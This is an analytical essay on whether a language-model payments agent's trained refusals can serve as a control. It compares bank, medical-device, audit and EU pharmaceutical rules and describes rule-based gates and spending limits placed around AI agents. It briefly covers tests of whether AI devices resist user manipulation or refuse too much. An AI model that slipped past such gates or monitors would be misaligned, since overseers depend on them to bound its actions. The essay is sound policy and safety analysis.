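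Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks. The senator warned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with growing risks from AI.

### Generative AI is outside the guidance but not outside supervision

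The footnote that excludes generative AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" also excludes agentic AI, such as the payments agent. A bank therefore can't treat SR 26-2 as the agencies' accepted method for testing such an agent. The exclusion also makes the guidance a weaker precedent for trained refusals, because supervisors accept statistical models that are sometimes wrong but have not extended the guidance to language models.

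But the agencies neither banned these systems nor concluded that banks can't control them. In the same footnote, they say that a bank's own risk management should determine suitable controls for any system outside the guidance. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, likewise argued that banks still have to deal with the risks. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that supervisors had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations.

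The agencies said in April that they would issue their planned request for information "in the near future", but they do not appear to have done so by early December 2026. They made an earlier request about AI in March 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, as described in Troutman's *Banking Regulatory Agencies Seek Information on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A consultation open in November 2026 was on a different subject, how banks manage the risks of outside suppliers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

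The OCC, one of the three agencies, has since gone further on its own. *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a bulletin of 4 November, announced a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI in general.) The framework itself (OCC, 2026) applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out. Payments are among the uses it covers.

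The OCC suggests that banks could apply stricter controls as the possible consequences of a failure grow. It would classify a system by those consequences, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents. By this reasoning, the payments agent's power to release $10 million matters more than whether its output varies.

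Variable output still affects how a bank should test the system. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, the OCC thinks some principles of model risk management may be useful for these systems, but banks may need to adapt them because the systems are not deterministic. Monitoring may need to cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. This suits the payments agent, whose average performance reveals little about how it handles the few bad requests. But the framework places no new requirements on banks, and most of its suggestions describe what a bank "may" or "could" do.

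State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group has also published questions, lists of documents and risk tiers for bank examiners to use when examining AI, as Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

### A broader definition in the UK

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, drew the boundary differently. Its 2023 principles on model risk (SS1/23) took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. The PRA's definition of a model is similar to the American one, but explicitly allows qualitative as well as quantitative output. The principles do not exclude generative AI. The PRA also expects banks to consider applying the relevant parts to rule-based methods that have a material effect on business decisions, even if those methods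 are not models.

A UK bank that used the payments agent would therefore have good reason to treat it as a model. It would then have to validate the agent independently, monitor its performance and consider restricting its use if it performed badly. The bank could apply some of the same scrutiny to the payee gate, since the gate also decides which payments go through. The PRA leaves each bank to set its own limits on acceptable performance, so even under the broader definition, the bank would have to decide how many of the 400 bad requests its agent may pay.

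## Statistical safeguards that medical regulators accept

Medical regulators accept some safeguards that they expect to fail at a known rate, even though a patient with an infected implant has no reserve like the spare capital a bank can use to cover a bad forecast. They allow sterilisation processes that may leave one item in a million contaminated. The FDA has also authorised diagnostic software that missed about one diseased patient in eight in its main trial.

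### Sterilising to one in a million

Manufacturers cannot guarantee that every syringe is free of living microbes, so regulators define "sterile" by a probability called the sterility assurance level (SAL), which is the chance that a living microbe remains on an item after sterilisation. The European standard EN 556-1 sets the SAL at one in a million (10⁻⁶) or less (Lambert, Hansen and colleagues, *Sterility Assurance Across-Sectors*, 2021). FDA's *Submission and Review of Sterility Information in Premarket Notification (510(k)) Submissions* (2024) recommends the same level for most devices, but one in a thousand for devices that touch only unbroken skin. A company that sold ten million syringes at exactly the one-in-a-million level would expect about ten to carry a living microbe, but would not know which ones.

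Testing finished items cannot establish a contamination rate as low as one in a million. To test a syringe, a laboratory puts it in a nutrient broth and waits to see whether anything grows, and the syringe cannot be sold afterwards. If 20 syringes show no growth, the true contamination rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, the laboratory would have to test about three million syringes and find no growth in any of them. A microbe from a technician's glove could also make a sterile syringe appear contaminated.

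Manufacturers instead measure how fast the process kills. Under constant conditions, a steriliser kills roughly the same proportion of the surviving microbes every minute. Microbiologists call the time it takes to kill 90% of them the D-value. Each further D-value divides the survivors by ten, which is a "one-log" reduction. If N₀ is the starting number of microbes, t the exposure time and D the D-value, the expected number of survivors is:

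N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

Suppose each syringe starts with 1,000 microbes and the D-value is two minutes. After six minutes, or three log reductions, an average of one microbe survives per syringe. After 18 minutes, or nine log reductions, the average is 1,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁶, so about one syringe in a million still carries a living microbe.

Manufacturers often leave a wide margin by testing the process on far more microbes, and tougher ones, than a real product would carry. In *Low temperature vaporized hydrogen peroxide sterilization of 3D printed devices*, researchers put at least a million spores of the species most resistant to the process on each test site, then ran the steriliser for half the normal exposure. If no spores survive, the half cycle has cut their number by a factor of about a million, a six-log reduction. The full cycle should achieve about 12 logs, leaving an expected 10⁶ ×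 10⁻¹² = 10⁻⁶ surviving spores per site.

The researchers ran three trials. If an average of one spore survived each half cycle, the chance of three clean trials would be about 5%, so three clean results support the six-log figure at about 95% confidence. The manufacturer infers the other six logs from the kill rate.

This inference would fail if a few microbes were much tougher than the rest. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) allows for that in its radiation dose tables. *Determination of the Sterilization Dose of Gamma-Ray Irradiation* reproduces part of one table, including these doses for products that start with an average of seven microbes.

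| Chance that a living microbe remains | Dose in kilograys (a unit of absorbed radiation) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13.7 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 17.1 |

Cutting the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 takes an extra 2.7 kilograys, while the last tenfold cut takes 3.4. The last step takes more because ISO assumes that microbes vary in their resistance, so those that survive a higher dose tend to be harder to kill.

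A manufacturer can directly test the model's predictions at the top of this table, where contaminated items are common enough to count. Under one of ISO's methods, it irradiates 100 items at the dose that the model predicts will leave one in a hundred contaminated, and accepts the model if no more than two show growth. It can then use the model to set a higher dose, at which contaminated items are too rare to observe.

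Lambert and colleagues give further reasons for confidence. Manufacturers validate the process at the places in the load and within the product that are hardest for the sterilant (the gas, heat or radiation) to reach, and they have to show that they can repeat the process reliably. This is why regulators prefer sterilising a product in its final package to assembling it from sterile parts in a clean room, where the manufacturer has to keep every microbe out.

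The FDA's scrutiny depends on how well it knows the sterilization method. For an established method such as steam, the agency asks the company to describe how it validated the process but doesn't ask for the data in the application. For a novel method such as microwaves or ultraviolet light, the agency intends to inspect the factory before clearing the device.

EN 556-1 calls its one-in-a-million figure a "theoretical" probability. The calculation covers only microbes that survive a correctly run process, so it leaves out contamination from a torn package or a pallet that missed the steriliser. If one package in 100,000 leaked, leaks would expose ten times as many items as the process was expected to leave contaminated. The manufacturer therefore needs other controls to make sure that each item was properly sterilised and stayed sterile.

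Some products can't withstand enough heat or radiation to reduce the chance of a surviving microbe to one in a million. EN 556-1 lets manufacturers ask regulators to accept a higher probability, such as one in 10,000, and ISO issued guidance in 2017 on how to justify this. Lambert and colleagues want manufacturers to use this option more often. All four worked for device makers or in consulting, so they had a commercial interest in more flexible rules, but they also argue that weaker sterilisation can be safer for patients than clean-room assembly.

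### Risk control under ISO 14971

Sterilisation is one of the ways a device maker reduces risk. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, covers all of them. It defines risk as a combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be.

ISO ranks safeguards in order of preference. The best is an inherently safe design, which "ensures that a hazardous situation cannot occur", according to *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, from BSI, the UK's national standards body. One of BSI's examples is electrical equipment whose live parts nobody can touch. If the maker can't remove the hazard, it should add protective measures, such as an alarm or an automatic cut-off, to make harm less likely or less severe. Warnings, instructions and training come last, because they work only if people follow them.

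The current edition of the standard (ISO, 2019) requires the maker to verify both that it has implemented each measure and that the measure is effective. Suppose an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, has an alarm for air bubbles in the tube. To verify implementation, the maker checks that the finished pump contains the alarm that the design specifies. That alarm could still sound too late or not at all, so to verify effectiveness, the maker might send bubbles through the tube and see whether the alarm sounds in time for a nurse to act.

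Some risk usually remains after this. The maker compares this residual risk with criteria that it set in its risk management plan. When the risk is too high and no further measure is practicable, the maker can still proceed if the medical benefits outweigh the risk. The maker also has to consider whether a safeguard creates new risks, as when nurses start to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. It then has to judge all the device's remaining risks together. The ISO standard does not set an acceptable failure rate, so it can accommodate a probabilistic safeguard.

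A safeguard that depends on a model's trained behaviour would be a protective measure at best. Suppose a language model sets the pump's flow rate and its developers have trained it to refuse dangerous doses. An overdose is still possible if the model fails to refuse, so the training does not make the design inherently safe, even if the developers might argue that training is part of the design. A pump whose motor could not reach a dangerous rate would remove that possibility. If the model only warned the nurse and left the decision to them, its warning would rank with the instructions.

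A rule-based gate that blocks high flow rates would also be a protective measure, so ISO's order of preference does not rank it above the trained refusal. But the gate is much easier to verify. A tester can read the rule and try values on either side of the limit, but can show that the refusal is effective only by measuring it over many different requests.

IEC 62304, the main standard for medical device software, has a stricter rule for classifying software by the harm it could cause. Under its 2015 amendment, the maker must assume that the software will fail and may count only safeguards outside it. A mechanical limit on the pump could therefore improve the classification, but the model's refusal or a gate inside the same software would not.

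### Diagnostic software with a measured error rate

The FDA accepts error most openly in diagnostic software, where researchers can compare the software's answers with the right ones. They report its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it flags) and its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears). A trial includes only a sample of patients, so each figure comes with a confidence interval, a range of true values reasonably consistent with the results.

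In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Its output is an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in 12 months, and no doctor has to interpret the photographs. The main trial supporting authorisation, which Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. For 819 of them, the researchers could compare the software's results with expert readings of more detailed images.

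| Expert reading | Patients | Software was right | Software was wrong | Share right (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 198 | 173 | 25 | 87% (about 82% to 92%) |
| No more than mild disease | 621 | 556 | 65 | 90% (about 87% to 92%) |

The 25 missed patients are 3% of everyone tested, but 13% of those who needed a referral. The second figure is the software's failure rate on demand. The measured sensitivity beat the researchers' preset target of 85%, but the interval extends below 85%, so the true sensitivity could be somewhat worse than the target.

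A failure rate of 13% is higher than the 5% to 10% that auditors typically tolerate. But the disease usually develops slowly, and patients the software misses should be tested again a year later. Many people with diabetes also go without eye examinations, so without the software they may not be tested at all.

The evidence for IDx-DR is unusually good. The Congressional Research Service notes that most AI devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Shroff (2026) reports in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* that of 1,357 authorised AI devices, only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, which enrol patients and then follow them, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. A device without a registered trial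 may still have a known error rate, because makers can also measure sensitivity and specificity on stored images, but that rate doesn't show that patients are better off.

### The FDA and generative AI

The FDA has not treated the use of a large general-purpose model as a reason to refuse a device. In September 2026 it cleared DeepHealth's chest X-ray software (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). The software uses a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) described it as reportedly one of the first of its kind. But this software only marks suspected abnormalities on an image, so a tester can compare its marks with an expert's.

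Free text is harder to score. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. The FDA's advisory committee on digital health had first met in November 2024 to consider generative devices, and MedTech Dive reported that it met again in 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices. In September 2025 the FDA also asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use, according to Malek's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

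*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper dated 18 August 2026, is the FDA's most detailed treatment of the subject so far. The agency stressed that the paper was neither guidance nor a proposed change of policy. In passages quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), it acknowledged that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for its usual testing. It suggested evaluating generative devices more like doctors, who qualify without facing every case they might meet in practice. Makers would test the finished device that patients or clinicians use, because tests of the underlying model alone could miss problems.

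Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes proposed testing in which makers would first run many laboratory tests covering up to ten areas, depending on the device. One test checks whether a device stays within its intended role when users try to manipulate it, and also counts refusing too much as a failure. This is much like measuring both the sensitivity and the specificity of a trained refusal. Another uses repeated runs and reworded questions to measure how much the answers vary.

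Makers would then confirm the results with clinical evidence. They could try the device on past patient data, or run it in a clinic while hiding its answers from the staff. They could also use actors as patients, have clinicians judge its answers to real cases, or run a prospective study. For questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggested comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". Either comparison would judge the device against fallible people, the same standard used to argue for accepting probabilistic controls in auditing.

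The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The FDA would treat advice on adjusting a patient's insulin as high-risk, even though it is only information, and advice on a poison ivy cream as low-risk.

The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA applications, strongly favours this trade because monitoring can catch failures that no earlier study would predict. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, pointed out that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. Lenz also noted that the paper does not explain how makers should set the design requirements that their pass marks would be based on. Monitoring also finds a failure only after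 the device has been used on a patient, and only if someone recognises the answer as wrong.

By November the FDA had received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The agency has not yet issued guidance on generative devices, and it has not banned models with variable output from critical tasks, as a draft European rule for medicines manufacturing would.

The FDA cleared UpDoc, a diabetes app, in December 2025. Its maker calls it the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models". According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose from a plan that the patient's doctor set.

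FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc does not mention a language model. The maker submitted software tests and studies of whether people could use the app safely, but no clinical study. Under a pre-approved plan for later changes, every update must pass all the tests and keep the "deterministic insulin dosing logic". The clearance may be consistent with the spokesperson's statement that no generative device has been authorised. FDA staff defined such a device in 2024 as one in which generative AI is "integral", and UpDoc may count instead as a dose calculator that patients can talk to.

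UpDoc is therefore weak evidence that the FDA accepts a language model's behaviour as a safeguard, since the fixed algorithm protects the patient from a badly reasoned dose. But if the software misheard a blood-sugar reading, the algorithm could correctly calculate a dose from the wrong number, just as a payment gate would approve a payment to an accomplice on its list.

MedTech Dive reports that the FDA is also running a pilot programme that lets some generative products collect data from real use without the usual prior authorisation. One participant offers therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. The FDA has given several other generative tools "breakthrough" status, which speeds up its work with the maker but does not authorise a sale. The latest is software that drafts radiology reports, as its maker announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

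### From medical devices to the payments agent

The sterilisation and IDx-DR figures both apply to a defined use. A manufacturer validates a sterilisation process for a particular product and way of loading the steriliser. IDx-DR's error rates apply to people with diabetes in primary care, and don't measure how well the software detects other eye diseases. A company could define its agent's job just as narrowly and measure how often the agent refuses payments to unapproved payees.

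Sterilisation experts can justify a failure rate far lower than any they have observed because they have a model of how the process kills microbes and have tested it where failures are common. The FDA had no such model for IDx-DR and relied on a trial whose patients resembled those the software would later examine. That trial supported a claim of about 87%, but could not support a one-in-a-million claim like the one made for sterilisation.

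The payments agent is closer to IDx-DR. Developers don't know of any amount of extra training that reliably divides a model's failures by ten, so the company could claim only the failure rate that its tests directly support. The test requests would also have to resemble the bad requests that the agent will receive, which is harder to arrange than a trial with typical patients because fraudsters can change their methods. With a representative test, the company could make a reasonable case for an agent that misses a few per cent of bad requests, as long as another control limits the resulting losses.

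## The case for no: a control should give the same result every time

Some people hold that a control must treat identical facts identically, so a low measured failure rate is not enough. On this view, an agent that might refuse a payment on Monday and release the same payment on Tuesday is not a control.

Part of the argument is about fairness. If the agent pays one of two identical requests and refuses the other, the company can't point to any fact that explains the difference. This matters more when a lender turns someone down. US rules require the lender to give reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered", as Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu note in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026). If the same application could have succeeded on another run, those factors don't fully explain the refusal, because it also depended on chance.

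An examiner may also want to rerun a decision. *LLM Output Drift* (2025), a study of language models in financial work, argues that banks must be able to reproduce an AI system's decisions months or years later. In its tests, models with seven or eight billion parameters gave the same output every time, while larger ones were less consistent. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) describes a system that chooses how to help a student by scoring five possible actions and taking the one with the highest score. The same record always leads to the same action, so an auditor can check a past decision by running it again, though this doesn't show that the action helped the student.

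People can also find a fault in a rule before it does any damage. A reviewer who reads a procedure that exempts small payments from the payee check can see the gap and close it. To find a fault in the agent, testers have to send it requests and see what happens, and they learn only about requests like the ones they send.

People who hold this view think auditors tolerate deviations because staff make mistakes, and that this tolerance does not cover a system that fails while working as designed.

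### Why auditors test automated controls lightly

Auditing standards partly support this view. The PCAOB expects automated controls to carry less risk than manual ones if the company's general IT controls are effective. These govern who can change programs, who can access them and how the computers run. Appendix B of AS 2201 also allows "benchmarking", in which the auditor relies on an earlier test result in later years.

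Suppose the auditor tests the payee gate this year by submitting one payment to an approved account and one to an unapproved account. The gate releases the approved payment and blocks the other. Next year, if the auditor confirms that the general IT controls still work and that nobody has changed the gate, the auditor may conclude that the gate is still effective without repeating the trial payments. The PCAOB allows this because entirely automated controls generally don't break down through human failure. The auditor still has to repeat the test after a period that depends on the circumstances.

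The agent's trained refusal fits these conditions much less well.

| What makes a control suitable for benchmarking | Payee gate | Agent's trained refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The control matches a defined program | Yes, a short piece of code | No, the auditor can identify the parameter file but not the part that refuses |
| The program rarely changes, and the company can prove it | Yes, from the change log and the date of the installed version | Only if the company holds its own copy of the model or the supplier discloses every change |
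| The data it depends on remain sound | The list of approved payees | The agent's instructions, the documents it consults and the wording of each invoice |
| Business conditions still match the design | Fails if, for example, banks adopt a new format for account numbers | Fails if bad requests stop resembling the ones in the test |

The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially useful for purchased software that the vendor doesn't let customers modify. A company that rents a language model can't modify it either, but the supplier can, and the company may not find out.

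An auditor would also find it harder to carry forward an agent's test result from one year to the next. An unchanged gate will give the same answer to last year's trial payments, but an unchanged agent with variable output might not, so the auditor would have to carry forward an estimated failure rate. Even if the company removed the variation, that estimate would hold only while the bad requests stayed similar.

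Rules can go out of date too. The PCAOB gives the example of a control designed for a file that contains only positive amounts. It stops working when negative amounts (credits) begin to appear in the account, even though the control is unchanged and as consistent as before.

Benchmarking therefore lets auditors rely on a rule with less testing, but the agent isn't ineligible as a control just because it can't be benchmarked. Benchmarking is optional for the auditor. Clerks' work doesn't qualify for it either, and auditors test that work again each year.

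### Europe's draft rule for medicines factories

Medicines regulators in Europe have gone further than auditors. In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which medicines inspectors from many countries coordinate their standards, began a consultation on PIC/S's *Annex 22*, which would add rules on AI to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines for medicines. According to *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026), inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the draft with PIC/S. Manufacturers outside the EU would have to follow the annex if they export there.

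The six-page draft covers "critical" uses of AI, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Models for these uses have to be static, meaning they don't go on learning while in operation, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs produce identical outputs. Models whose output might vary "should not be used in critical GMP applications", and the draft excludes generative AI and large language models by name. US bank supervisors merely left such systems out of their guidance on models. Under the draft, a manufacturer could still use a language model for less critical work if a qualified person was responsible for checking that the output was suitable.

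The draft allows models to make some errors. Suppose a manufacturer wants a camera and a frozen image classifier to replace the people who inspect vials for cracks. Before testing begins, an expert in the process has to approve a description of the task, including rare kinds of crack, and set pass marks for measures such as sensitivity and specificity. The pass marks can vary by kind of defect, but they have to be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. The manufacturer therefore has to know how many cracked vials its inspectors miss. Drapeau believes most organisations have never measured this.

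PIC/S and the Commission also set detailed conditions for the test:

- The test images have to cover common and rare cases, in large enough numbers to give adequate statistical confidence.
- The manufacturer has to verify which vials are really cracked, for example by asking several experts independently.
- People who develop the model should not have access to the test images. If a company can't keep its staff apart, anyone who may have seen the images has to work on the model with a colleague who hasn't.
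- The system records which features of an image contributed to each decision, and a reviewer checks that they are relevant.
- If the model's confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having it answer "undecided".

Once the classifier is in use, the manufacturer has to monitor its performance, assess whether each change requires retesting, and watch for images unlike those it was meant to handle.

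Under the draft, a frozen classifier that catches 93% of cracked vials could pass if the inspectors catch 90%, even though it misses seven in every 100. A model that catches 99% could not pass if it sometimes gave different answers for the same image. The draft is a precedent against variable output, but it also supports accepting a known error rate.

Repeatability has practical value here. If a cracked vial gets through, engineers can run the same image again, see the same mistake, correct the model and confirm that the correction worked. With variable output, one successful rerun might be luck. Testers can allow for this by running each image many times, so variation adds work but is not an obvious reason for a ban. The draft's requirement also guarantees the same result only for an identical image. Two photographs of the same vial are never exactly alike, so a deterministic classifier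 could still accept the vial on one pass and reject it on the next.

The drafters present the exclusion of language models as a consequence of the rule on variable output. But a company can make some language models repeatable, as the small models in the financial study show, and the draft would exclude them anyway. Drapeau thinks that variation alone is not the main problem, since drug makers already control variable processes such as biological assays. A language model has trouble with several of the draft's other conditions:

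- A manufacturer that buys a model trained on much of the internet can't prove that its test cases were not in the training data.
- A model's explanation of its answer may not describe how it reached that answer.
- The probability that a model gives to a piece of text is not the probability that the text is true, so it is a poor guide to when the model should answer "undecided".
- A supplier may change a hosted model on its own schedule.

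These are better reasons for caution than variable output. They would also apply to a language model that always gave the same answer, but not to every system whose output varies.

### The EMA reconsiders the exclusion

By February 2026 the draft had attracted about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026). At a meeting that month, industry associations asked to be allowed to use language models in critical work, under a strong risk-management framework. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), an industry body, had already asked the regulators to drop the restriction to deterministic models. ISPE (2025) also complained that the draft divides uses into critical and non-critical, when risk comes in degrees, and doesn't explain what a "direct impact" is. But an article published by ISPE describes language models as "not suitable for active critical GMP decision processing".

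Klimas challenged the exclusion most directly in *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output*, a post on the society's blog. Trained staff don't always reach the same result from the same inputs either, so drug makers test how well they perform. To qualify people who inspect sterile products, a company can show them a set of containers with known defects several times and calculate how often they reject each one. An automated system can replace the inspectors if it does at least as well. Klimas would use the same method for AI with variable output.

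This precedent is strong because it comes from the industry the draft would regulate, and an inspector who misses a defect can harm a patient. However, Klimas concedes that AI failures can be more abrupt and systemic than human ones. Klimas would also consider excluding variable systems from some uses, such as irreversible decisions to release a batch, or controls that run without human oversight or any independent check.

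The EMA has taken these objections seriously. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs its inspectors' working group, discussed them in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026). He said in May that the drafting group had to decide whether the text could move away from distinguishing deterministic from probabilistic models and focus instead on a model's impact on patients and products, and on how the manufacturer could reduce the risk.

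EMA held an open workshop on the question on 30 June 2026, and the drafting group reviewed the experts' contributions in private the next day. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from EFPIA, a drug makers' trade association, for both the opening comments from industry and the first topic. The agency also invited academics and other regulators.

The workshop's page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions for the experts. The agency asked how far "guardrails", meaning safeguards around a model, can reliably prevent or contain invented data and wrong recommendations, what evidence would show that they work, and what should happen when they fail. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough, and whether the effort could become so great that a manufacturer shouldn't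 use the model at all.

The agency expected the workshop to produce a report, but it does not appear to have published one by early December. In February it hoped to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but by mid-June EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) put publication in early 2027. The annex was still a draft on 4 November, when the consultant Bhandari discussed it in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The clearest regulatory precedent for banning variable output is therefore a proposal that its drafters are reconsidering.

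In January 2025, according to Drapeau, the FDA instead issued draft guidance with a seven-step method for judging whether an AI model is credible enough for a particular use.

### Putting a rule around the model

Many engineers agree that a model's own behaviour isn't a control, but they still use models, with a rule-based gate between the model and its actions. Software vendors and compliance consultants recommend this too, but they often sell the software or the advice, so their support shows only that the view is popular.

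The gate has to act before the money is transferred. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) objects to designs that check only an agent's final output, because the agent may already have done something harmful by then. The paper proposes an architecture but doesn't test it.

Guda and colleagues describe gates in a live system that verifies the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. Whenever an agent tries to use a tool, such as a credit bureau search, software checks that the agent's role permits the tool, that the data are allowed to go where the tool would send them, and that the policy behind the action is current. If any check fails, a person takes over the case. About four in five cases now finish on the same day, compared with a typical two to three days under the old mix of manual work and fixed rules. The faster turnaround doesn't show that the decisions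 are more accurate.

A gate also needs facts that the model can't alter. In *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (2026), software stores the card number a customer enters and passes it directly to the later steps, so the number never depends on text the model generates. The payment service in *TrustBound* (2026) takes the price only from the merchant's signed checkout. If the checkout is for $200 and the agent separately supplies a price of $1, the service rejects the payment.

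Some designers can prove a limit on what an agent spends. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), each payment goes through an instruction with its own spending limit, such as a single-use virtual card. Software outside the model records the limits in a ledger. For each instruction j, let a be the amount charged, u the limit that the payment provider issued and r the limit in the ledger. If the software keeps the ledger's total within the budget B, then:

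Σaⱼ ≤ Σuⱼ ≤ Σrⱼ ≤ B

Suppose the budget is $10,000 and the agent already has instructions with limits of $4,000, $3,000 and $2,000. If it asks for another $1,500, the total would be $10,500, so the software refuses.

The proof depends on the payment provider. The agent can exceed its budget if the provider lets fees push a charge above its limit or accepts a charge without an instruction. *ActWithin* (2026), which bounds the losses from wrong payments in a batch, also relies on stated assumptions about enforcement and information. A budget also limits only the amount, so the agent could stay within it and send all $10,000 to a fraudster.

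Gates work best when someone has already turned the task into rules. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) compared ordinary software with three AI models on governance reviews, giving each the same written policies and prepared facts. The software passed all 1,700 checks, while the models passed about 95%, 83% and 74%. This is good evidence against using a language model to apply a rule that ordinary software can apply. But the software's perfect score mainly shows that the rules and facts were complete enough for a program to use. The paper acknowledges that the score doesn't measure the cost of preparing them.

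Two papers on investment advice show how work can be divided between a language model and deterministic software. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (2026) reports that leading models failed mainly in computation rather than judgement, and that a deterministic layer removed the computation failures. In *An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application* (2026), a language model reviews proposed trades, but the software applies the numerical limits itself. If a share price has moved by 10% or more in ten days, the software blocks the trade, whatever the model concluded. It issues a warning for a movement of 6% to 10%. The model still judges matters that the limits don't cover.

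### Consistent mistakes

A control can give the same result every time and still be wrong. Bhandari advised a drug maker that used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of incidents at its factories. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. When reports from the packaging site lacked words from the training data, such as "sterile", the tool rated the incidents as low or medium risk, even though some should have been rated high. The quality team approved every rating because each one looked reasonable by itself, and reviewers noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of results.

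Consistency made this error worse in one way, because every serious incident at the packaging site was exposed to it. But it also made the error easier to recognise once someone looked at the results together. The same number of random mistakes, spread over all the sites, might have left no pattern to find.

Fixed rules have the same weakness. Guda and colleagues report that an old policy remained among the documents that the agents in the identity-checking system consulted. The system therefore treated customers consistently but wrongly, demanding extra checks that they no longer needed. A safeguard that required a person to approve each new policy had delayed the update. An internal audit, rather than the tests in which people attacked the system, found the problem.

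Fairness also requires more than a deterministic model can provide. Two honest suppliers will rarely word their invoices identically, and a deterministic language model may pay one and refuse the other because of the wording, even though the facts that matter are the same. The payee gate avoids this because it ignores the wording. Equal treatment is therefore a good reason to prefer a rule, but a weaker reason to prefer a language model with its randomness turned off.

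An examiner may not need to rerun the model either. In the identity-checking system, every action carries a case number, and software records each use of a tool before it happens. Months later, an examiner can still find the policy, the evidence and the recorded reasons for a decision. Examiners review decisions made by people in roughly the same way, because people can't be rerun. The weakness is that a model's recorded reasons may not be its real ones.

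### Where the payments agent needs judgement

When the goal is to pay only approved payees, the case for no is convincing. If the list is correct, the gate blocks all 400 bad requests in a year, while an agent that fails on 5% of them pays about 20. An auditor can read the gate's code, test it with a few payments and rely partly on that test next year. The company has little reason to depend on the agent's refusal instead. It would still need good controls over who can add a payee, and someone to help honest new suppliers that the gate blocks.

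The argument is much weaker for fraud by approved suppliers. Suppose another 100 requests a year come from approved suppliers billing for work they never did. The gate releases all 100. The company could add a rule that each invoice must match an order and a delivery record. That would stop some of them, but not a supplier whose accomplice in the warehouse had signed for goods that never arrived. Fraudsters would look for gaps in the rules. Harmful advice is just as hard to capture in a rule, because whether a sentence is dangerous can depend on who is asking and why.

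Someone who insists on identical results could send these invoices to a person. But people vary too, so anyone who holds this view must either reject human review, which leaves the company with no control over this kind of fraud, or explain why variation is acceptable in a person but not in a model. They could argue that a manager can take responsibility for a decision, or that one model's blind spot may affect every payment in the company, but neither reason depends on whether the model would give the same answer twice.

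If the company keeps both safeguards, an auditor should mainly measure how the agent handles the false invoices that the gate lets through. The agent's 95% success with unapproved payees then matters little, because the gate would catch those payments anyway. If the agent refuses only 60 of the 100 false invoices, its failure rate on demand for that objective is 40%, which the 95% figure would not show.

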